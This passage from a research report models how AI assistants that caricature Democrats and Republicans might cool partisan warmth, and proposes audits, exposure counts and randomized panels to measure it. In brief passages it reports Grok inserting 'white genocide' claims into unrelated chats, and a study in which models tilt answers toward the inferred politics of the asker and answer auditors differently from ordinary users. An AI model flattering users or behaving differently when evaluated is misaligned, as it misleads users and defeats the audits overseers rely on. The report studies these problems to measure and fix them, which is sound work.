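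The number of relevant conversations matters most to the estimate because it varies 50-fold between the low and high cases. The effect of each conversation varies 12-fold, the share of people exposed about sixfold, and the contribution of retention twofold. The number of relevant conversations is also the input researchers could measure most easily, by counting how often assistants describe partisans and checking those descriptions against surveys.

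The effect on a population would be larger if coldness lasted as long as some opinions do. In the side experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, which implies a weekly retention of about 0.84. That value would raise the middle case from 0.01 points to about 0.05.

If half of adults are exposed, each exposed person has to become 2 points colder for the whole population to become 1 point colder on average. At the middle values of x and r, that takes 1.5 caricatures a week, or 78 a year, which is more than 20 times the number of conversations about society that politically active people in the Rutgers panel had. If every one of those conversations contained a caricature, each caricature would have to lower warmth by about 22 points to have the same effect. The strongest treatment in the megastudy changed animosity by 10.5 points.

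AI use is growing quickly, so f may not stay where it is. A tenfold increase would bring the middle case to 0.1 points.

### Why billions of messages can have a small average effect

Free Systems argues that even half a percent of a huge number of conversations means a very large number of Americans learning about their government, and that a technology used by billions can influence elections through a small share of its use. Zu cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025, when ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week. Zu found that 3.9% of conversations in public collections were political. If the same share of ChatGPT messages was political, people sent about 700 million political messages a week.

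But that is only one message per user. The average shift depends on how many caricatures each person sees, and adding users increases only the total.

The formula also doesn't account for the diminishing returns of repetition. If each conversation moves a user halfway from their current belief toward the assistant's portrayal, four conversations close 94% of the distance, and a fifth changes little. One repeated caricature therefore probably couldn't produce the high case's 3.5 points per exposed user, since the estimate of 3 points already assumed that people believed the worst. The effects of caricatures on different subjects could still add up.

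Reach also limits deliberate persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. It still concludes that chatbots were unlikely to pose a substantial threat at the time, because campaigns would struggle to get enough people to talk to them, and it predicts that the risk will grow as more people use them. A company whose assistant accidentally caricatures partisans doesn't have to recruit anyone, but only people who ask something that prompts the caricature will see it.

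### Errors that don't average out

Scale also matters because people who use the same assistant can all pick up the same error. If a thousand people each ask a different neighbor what Republicans think, some neighbors will exaggerate and others will understate, so part of the error cancels out. If all thousand ask an assistant that places Republicans half a point too far right, and believe it, they will be half a point off on average, and adding another million users won't shrink that error.

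Using several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose N sources have equally large typical errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Then:

typical error of their average = typical error of one × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) estimated ρ by having GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts leaves 92% of the error of a single forecast when the correlation is 0.77, as it was for the models, and 68% when it is 0.2, which is within the typical range for people.

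The figure of 0.77 may overstate how much the models' reasoning has in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had any particular bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that how alike models look depends on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

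Bang and colleagues' persona tests are more direct evidence, since all three models exaggerated the gap between the parties. Someone who switched from one of these models to another would probably still see the gap exaggerated, but by a different amount. Models differ in which party they portray less accurately, so that part of the error might partly cancel out. Separate products can also share a model or training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that such sharing makes different organizations' systems fail the same people.

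Americans already exaggerate in the same direction, however, so assistants aren't replacing independent errors. This shared bias is why Americans' average guesses about the out-party are so wrong. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT followed nearly the same pattern across subjects as the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87, though from only five subjects). This suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

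Spiro also tested whether people's forecasts moved toward the models' answers after ChatGPT's launch, using 179 questions that were open both before and after it. They moved no further than their general movement toward the truth would explain. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Ordinary users asking about the other party may defer more.

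Because few companies supply AI assistants, one company's decision can also quickly change what a great many people read. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. A company could spread or correct a caricature of partisans just as quickly.

### What the assistant replaces

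An assistant may replace another source, and the sign of its effect can depend on which source it replaces. In an invented example, surveys find the parties 1 point apart on some issue, and a user who thinks they are 1.7 points apart moves halfway toward the gap implied by whatever source they consult. An assistant that implies a gap of 2.2 points would move the user's estimate to 1.95. That is lower than the 2.35 they would reach after reading a partisan social media feed that implies 3 points, but higher than the 1.45 they would reach after reading a neutral voter guide that implies 1.2.

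| What the user would have done otherwise | Belief without the assistant | Belief with the assistant | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the partisan feed | 2.35 | 1.95 | −0.40 |
| Looked nothing up | 1.70 | 1.95 | +0.25 |
| Read the neutral guide | 1.45 | 1.95 | +0.50 |

The assistant exaggerates in all three rows, but it makes the user's beliefs more accurate in the first. If it replaced only the feed and the guide, it would have to replace the feed at least 56% of the time to avoid making beliefs less accurate on average.

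The comparison also depends on how much users trust each source. A user who moves 60% of the way toward a seemingly neutral assistant's portrayal would end at 2.0. The same user might move only 20% of the way toward the portrayal in a feed they know to be partisan, and end at 1.96. The assistant would then do slightly more damage, even though its portrayal was much closer to the truth.

Zu suggests that without AI assistants, people would have taken many of their political requests to search engines, government websites or other people, or not made them at all. These alternatives are mostly less partisan than a social media feed. But Free Systems quotes New York Times reporting that voters were using AI to get around political advertising and commentary, which may well exaggerate more than an assistant does.

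*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* provides the closest experimental evidence, but it compares exaggerating chatbots with what users already believed, not with partisan media or search results. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the gap ratios of all three sources on the same issues and find out which of the other two people give up when they turn to an assistant.

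The low, middle and high cases all compare seeing a caricature with getting no new information. The harm would be smaller than estimated if assistants mostly replace angrier or more exaggerated sources, and larger if they mostly replace accurate ones.

### Effects on people who don't use assistants

If a user publishes text that an assistant drafted, any caricature in it can reach many readers. Zu found that people ask for drafts of political text far more often than they state political opinions. If a thousand people read a post that lowers each reader's warmth toward the other party by 0.1 points, the combined effect equals that of 100 conversations that each lower one user's warmth by 1 point.

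Researchers have studied only parts of this route. The experiment on X didn't test AI-written posts, and the Reddit study didn't measure how readers felt. No experiment appears to have tested whether exaggerated descriptions of partisans in AI-written news make readers more hostile.

Exaggerated views of partisans could also reach the public through simulated voters. If campaigns or journalists survey AI personas instead of people, they may conclude that the parties are further apart than they are, and then tell the public so. Bang and colleagues found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as in real people's.

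Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, examined how such errors affect decisions. They gave four models the demographic profiles of people from two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. Among real Americans, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to 67%. The models made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and they would have picked the wrong group to target in half of the American cases. The more capable models did no better.

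A campaign relying on such results might ignore voters who would have listened, or prepare messages for an electorate angrier than the real one. A news outlet that published them would be spreading an exaggerated picture of partisans, and the percentages might make it more convincing. Chen and colleagues tested only personas built from demographic profiles, and models trained on survey data might perform better. Their evidence is about the quality of decisions, and no study appears to have traced a simulated poll to a change in what the public thinks of either party.

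Replacing real polls with simulated surveys would also remove the standard for judging whether a portrayal is exaggerated. Corrections like those in the megastudy could then repeat the error they were meant to fix.

### Strong partisans and election weeks

A tiny average effect can include larger effects on a few people. If the middle case's average change of 0.01 points came entirely from 1% of adults, each of them would be one point colder.

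The effect is probably largest among heavy users, because f is highest for them. Velez and colleagues found larger effects among people who had used their assistant most before the experiment, but most of the differences they found between subgroups could have been due to chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether the effect would be larger for strong partisans. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, warmth seemed to persist mostly among the more extreme participants. If coldness persists in the same way, r would be higher for strong partisans. But many of them already rate the out-party near 0, so their thermometer ratings can't fall much further. And in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, open argument moved people with strong opinions no more than others, and possibly less.

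There is stronger evidence that use is concentrated before elections. Anthropic reports that most people who discussed the midterms with Claude wanted information, such as where a candidate stood. In judicial races and ballot measures, which get less attention, people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. An assistant that explained a ballot measure by what "Democrats" and "Republicans" want could reach these people when they had little other information.

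The share of Claude conversations about elections and voting was about ten times as large on Election Day as in late September. If relevant conversations became ten times as common for a whole week, f in the middle case would rise from 0.03 to 0.3. Exposed users would end the week about 0.31 points colder on average, instead of the usual 0.04. Across all adults, the average shift would be just under 0.08 points, falling to about 0.03 a week later.

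## What monitoring could detect the effect

National surveys would never detect an effect as small as the middle estimate of 0.01 points. Researchers could still find out whether assistants caricature partisans, how often users see those caricatures, and whether a more accurate assistant would make people feel warmer toward the other party. Anyone can test an assistant's answers cheaply, but measuring how often users see caricatures requires the companies' help. Companies' current political-bias tests mostly check whether an assistant treats the two sides alike, so an assistant that exaggerated both parties equally could pass.

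### Why national surveys can't settle the matter

Suppose Americans' warmth toward the opposing party falls by 2 points between 2024 and 2028. AI use will have grown over those years, but people will also have lived through a presidential campaign, four years of news and changes in social media. The trend alone can't show which of these caused the drop.

National surveys are also too imprecise to detect the effect. If two surveys each sample 2,000 people and responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the surveys' averages has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. That is nearly as large as the high estimate of AI's effect and about 150 times the middle estimate.

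Comparing heavy AI users with other people doesn't isolate the effect of AI on hostility, because people choose how much they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot about politics every day probably cared more about politics to begin with. Following the same people over time accounts for permanent differences between them, but people ask about politics most around elections, when their feelings about the other party may be changing for other reasons.

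### Auditing descriptions of partisans

A good audit starts with a new survey of Democrats and Republicans, because an outdated benchmark can make an accurate assistant appear to exaggerate. The survey should ask where respondents stand on a range of issues, how warmly they feel toward the other party and whether they support political violence. It should also ask about personal traits, which the ANES doesn't cover, such as whether respondents think the other side is selfish.

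Researchers would then ask assistants about the same subjects, phrasing the questions as users would. "What do Republican voters think about gun control?" may produce a different answer from "Why are Republicans against gun control?", which implies that they all are. "Explain the gun control debate" mentions no party, so the answer would show whether the assistant brings up partisans unprompted. Some questions should ask about voters and others about members of Congress, with a separate benchmark for each group.

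The assistant's guess about who is asking can also affect the result. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions from the Pew Research Center and checked whether their answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view," and rose to between 85% and 93% when "progressive Democrat" replaced "conservative Republican."

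Some of the shift may have come from models treating the sentence as an instruction to answer as a Republican, and the study measured the models' own stated opinions, not their descriptions of partisans. Still, when Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably questioning them, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the questions were multiple-choice. An audit that looks like a questionnaire may therefore get different answers from the ones ordinary users get. Auditors should write as users do and ask each question as a Democrat, as a Republican and with no stated politics. They should also repeat the questions with the assistant's memory on and off, as the Algorithms+Elections Project did with real accounts.

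Ordinary answers seldom contain numbers, so auditors need a way to measure what a sentence like "Republicans generally oppose new restrictions" implies. They could show each answer to a few hundred people and ask where they think the average supporter of each party stands. Because these readers would bring their own exaggerated beliefs, even an accurate answer might leave them thinking the parties are further apart than they are. Another group should therefore read a reference answer that gives the survey results. Comparing the two groups' estimates would show how much of the exaggeration comes from the assistant. A language model could replace the readers at lower cost, but auditors would first need to check its estimates against human judgments, since models also exaggerate when they estimate partisans' views.

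### What an audit should report

The gap ratio should come with a margin of error. Suppose a survey of 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans finds them 1 point apart on a 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each party. The true gap could plausibly be from 0.87 to 1.13 points. If an assistant implies a gap of 2 points, its gap ratio is between 1.8 and 2.3, and variation among its answers widens that range. Monitors could also check what chance alone would produce, as Bang and colleagues did. They drew 200 random half-samples of real respondents and compared each with a separate sample of real people, using the same statistics they used for the models.

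An audit should also report the spread of views within each party. In the example above, if opinions follow a bell curve, about 25% of Democrats are more conservative than the average Republican. If the spread shrank to 41% of its real size, as it did for GPT-6.1 Sol's personas, that share would fall to about 5%, even with a gap ratio of 1. Bang and colleagues found that the spread was 56% to 63% of its real size for Gemma 4's personas and 83% to 91% for Qwen3.8-27B's. Auditors who use personas should ask each one the same question twice, because random answers can look like real variety.

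Auditors should separately score how much hostility the assistant attributes to partisans. They could compare how coldly it suggests Democrats feel toward Republicans with the feeling thermometer ratings Democrats actually give Republicans, and do the same for support for violence.

Companies should repeat the audit whenever they release a new model and on a fixed schedule between releases, because the instructions that accompany every conversation can change in the meantime. They should audit both the consumer app and the model that outside developers use, since those instructions may be present only in the app.

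### What existing tests score

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an argument for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. A Claude model then grades the answers on three measures:

- **Even-handedness** is whether both requests get equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
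- **Opposing perspectives** is whether an answer acknowledges the other side of the argument.
- **Refusals** are cases in which the model declines to help.

The main score measures even-handedness. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 in September, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5.

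These scores are a poor measure of caricature. Suppose surveys find the parties 1 point apart on health care, and an assistant places each party's supporters 0.6 points too far from the center. The gap ratio is 2.2, a large exaggeration. The assistant can still score high on even-handedness if it writes equally detailed and persuasive essays for each side. The system card attributes part of Mythos 5.1's improvement to more equal treatment of requests for funny stories that argue a political position, but two equally unfair stories could also count as equal treatment.

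Anthropic says it wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support, an aim that comes closer to the problem. None of the three measures tests this directly, but Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders could add one that does.

The grading seems fairly consistent. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders agreed on only 85% of pairs in a similar test. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the two models differed, GPT-5 sometimes accepted vague answers that didn't do what the user asked, or pairs in which one side got a more persuasive answer. But agreement between graders can't reveal caricature if neither is told to look for it.

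OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating personal political opinions, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower meaning less bias. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models.

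Some of these prompts would suit a test for caricature. One is "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants coming from the southern border?" An accurate answer would give the share of conservatives who hold that view and the kinds of immigration they oppose. The five measures might detect an answer that treats conservatives unfairly, but they don't compare its description of conservatives with survey results.

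Outside researchers' tests can also miss exaggeration that affects all parties equally. *NewsBench* (2026) uses rules written by experts to judge whether an answer favors the American left or right. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) give the best possible score to "symmetric treatment of both topics." *Polistemics* (2026), which covers Germany and the Netherlands, measures even-handedness as the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores across parties. If a model distorted every party to the same degree, that difference would be zero. But *Polistemics* also scores faithfulness, so equal distortion could still lower a model's overall result. Its comparison across parties is one way to extend an audit to countries with more than two large parties.

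### A test that measures people's opinions

For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models, or chat about travel as a comparison. They then compared changes of opinion on 65 proposals with the changes in earlier deliberative polls, in which people read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. They treat a similar pattern of change as a sign that the assistant's influence is healthy.

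Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while conversations with the models left it about the same (+0.03, well within chance). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may agree with users too readily, but didn't test this.

An assistant could do well on this benchmark and still caricature partisans, because the study measured neither what participants believed about the other party nor how they felt about it. Questions about both would be easy to add. About three quarters of participants discussed policy and a quarter discussed travel. If warmth ratings had an SD of 25 points, an experiment of that size could detect a difference of about 2.5 points, or 1.5 points if earlier ratings correlated at 0.8 with later ones. Such an experiment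 could test for a sizable effect right after a conversation, but not for a small one that builds up over months of use.

### Counting what users see

An audit shows what an assistant says when researchers ask about partisans. Estimating the effect on the public also requires knowing how often users receive such descriptions, and only AI companies' records of real conversations can show that reliably.

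A company could have a language model read a random sample of conversations and answer a few fixed questions about each one. Does the assistant describe a party's voters? Does it make a claim that can be checked against surveys, and if so, is the claim exaggerated? Did the user ask for a joke or an imitation? The system would output only totals, as with the topic data that Anthropic already releases.

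OpenAI has already applied its bias test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 3.9% of responses were political, the share Zu found in public collections of conversations, then less than about 0.26% of political responses would have shown signs of bias. Users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and if each got one response, 0.01% would be 1.8 million responses a week. The test was for political bias rather than caricatures of partisans, so the number of caricatures could be higher or lower.

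Rare events are hard to count accurately. Suppose 0.5% of conversations describe a party's voters, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 1.45% of all conversations, and only about a third of those would be real cases. If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

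Here that gives (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.5%. To measure the error rates, people have to read some conversations and check the classifier's decisions. They could use conversations that volunteers have agreed to share, so nobody has to read other users' private messages.

The results should show how many caricatures each user sees, as well as the total. A thousand caricatures could mean that a thousand people saw one each or that ten people saw a hundred each, and seeing a hundred could affect a person much more than seeing one. Companies should also keep separate counts for AI summaries in search results and for drafts that users may publish.

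### A randomized panel

The best way to find out whether ordinary use increases hostility is to randomly assign people to different assistants. Researchers would recruit a large panel, measure everyone's feelings and beliefs, and then give half of them an ordinary assistant and the other half the same assistant with instructions to describe partisans accurately, for example by saying what share of a party's voters hold a view. An audit would first have to confirm that the second assistant was more accurate and didn't differ in other ways, such as tone.

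Over several months, one group would use the current assistant and the other a more accurate version, both for whatever they liked. Nobody would get a worse assistant than the one already on the market, which avoids the ethical problem of deliberately misleading people. The study would measure the benefit of making the assistant more accurate, which is what a company needs to know. It couldn't show whether people would be better off without AI, since both groups would use it.

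The panel would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, the standard deviation of warmth toward the out-party was 22.8 points among Democrats and 24.4 among Republicans, so a standard deviation of 25 is a cautious assumption. Detecting a difference of 1 point then requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² = 9,800 people per group, or about 10,000.

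Measuring people's feelings beforehand lowers the number of people needed. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at r, it is multiplied by 1 − r². If r is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, so about 3,600 people per group would be enough.

| Correlation between earlier and later ratings | People needed per group to detect 1 point |
|---|---|
| No earlier rating | about 10,000 |
| 0.6 | about 6,400 |
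| 0.7 | about 5,100 |
| 0.8 | about 3,600 |

A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic for ratings taken several months apart, since ratings taken before and after a five-minute chat correlated at only 0.71. Averaging two or three ratings at each stage would reduce random variation. Researchers should also allow for dropouts. If 20% left, they would need to start with 4,500 people per group to finish with 3,600.

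The larger difficulty is that most participants would rarely ask anything that leads the assistant to describe partisans. If only a quarter of them did, and the better assistant made those people 1 point warmer, the average difference between the groups would be 0.25 points. Detecting that takes 16 times as many people as detecting a 1-point difference, or about 58,000 per group even with a correlation of 0.8. Detecting the middle estimate of 0.04 points per exposed user would take more than 2 million people per group. A panel of 3,600 per group couldn't detect an effect that small, but a finding of no difference would rule out an average effect much larger than about 0.7 points.

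Researchers could get more from the same money by recruiting people who often discuss politics with AI and running the panel through an election, though the result would then apply only to those users. They should also measure beliefs about partisans' views, which may respond more clearly than feelings do. If people's guesses about where the average Republican stands have an SD of 1.5 on a 7-point scale, a study with about 3,500 people per group could detect a shift of 0.1 points, even without an earlier measurement.

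Researchers should measure participants' feelings about the parties at random times during the study, because an effect that fades within days could disappear before a single final survey. Frequent political surveys might make people think more about the parties, so each participant should answer only a few.

### Who could do the work

Universities, polling organizations and journalists could run the audit now, since they need only accounts with the main assistants and a good survey. Academics could also run the panel, as Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment showed. A company could run a far larger version by releasing an accuracy update to a random half of its users first and surveying both halves. This would require users' consent and outside researchers to oversee the analysis.

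Outsiders have the least access to data on exposure. In a workable arrangement, independent researchers would write the classification questions, the company would run them on its own records, and an auditor would check the totals.

AI companies differ in how much they publish about political bias. Anthropic says it runs its even-handedness test before each model launch, and it is working with three outside organizations on a broader review that includes political conversations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions the company's 2025 bias test but gives no new scores. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found no discussion of bias in Google's statement on elections and no clear election policies at xAI.

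No American law appears to require companies to measure or report how their assistants describe partisans. The European Union comes closer. The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce certain risks its service poses to society, including risks to elections.

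*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the law also requires independent audits and lets approved researchers request data to study these risks. The law names effects on civic discourse and elections, but nothing as specific as exaggerated descriptions of voters, so researchers would have to argue that such descriptions count. Other researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which presumably excludes private conversations.

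It also isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The designation rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function as a related system, but the Commission hasn't decided. OpenAI's own bias test, by contrast, leaves out answers that rely on web search. So neither the new duties nor the existing test is certain to cover everything an assistant might tell users about partisans.

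### When a company should make a correction

If an assistant tells users something false about tens of millions of people, the company should fix it without waiting for proof that it increases hostility. The fix may need only a change to the assistant's standing instructions. The company should correct an exaggeration when the gap ratio's whole margin of error is above what comparisons between real samples produce, which was at most 1.09 in Bang and colleagues' data. Correction is most urgent when the assistant exaggerates more than its users already do, or falsely claims that a party's supporters favor violence or cheating.

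Companies should apply this rule to each issue and each party, because an average can hide a serious error. But if an audit covers 100 issues and uses 95% margins of error, two or three will look exaggerated by chance. A company should repeat the test with new wordings before acting on any single result.

More drastic measures, such as refusing to imitate partisans at all, need stronger evidence because they take something useful away from users. If a panel study found evidence of harm, that could justify them. Exposure counts can help determine when a panel is worth its cost. For example, if many users saw one caricature a week, those users would be about 1.3 points colder just after each one, under the middle assumptions about effect size and fading.

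After any correction, the company should run the audit again and check for errors in both directions, since an assistant that understates the gap, with a ratio of 0.6 for example, would also misinform its users. Refusing to describe partisans isn't a good solution. Bernard questions why the two companies' tests treat refusals as a sign of political bias, but whether or not they are, an accurate answer is more useful than a refusal to someone who wants to know what the other side thinks.
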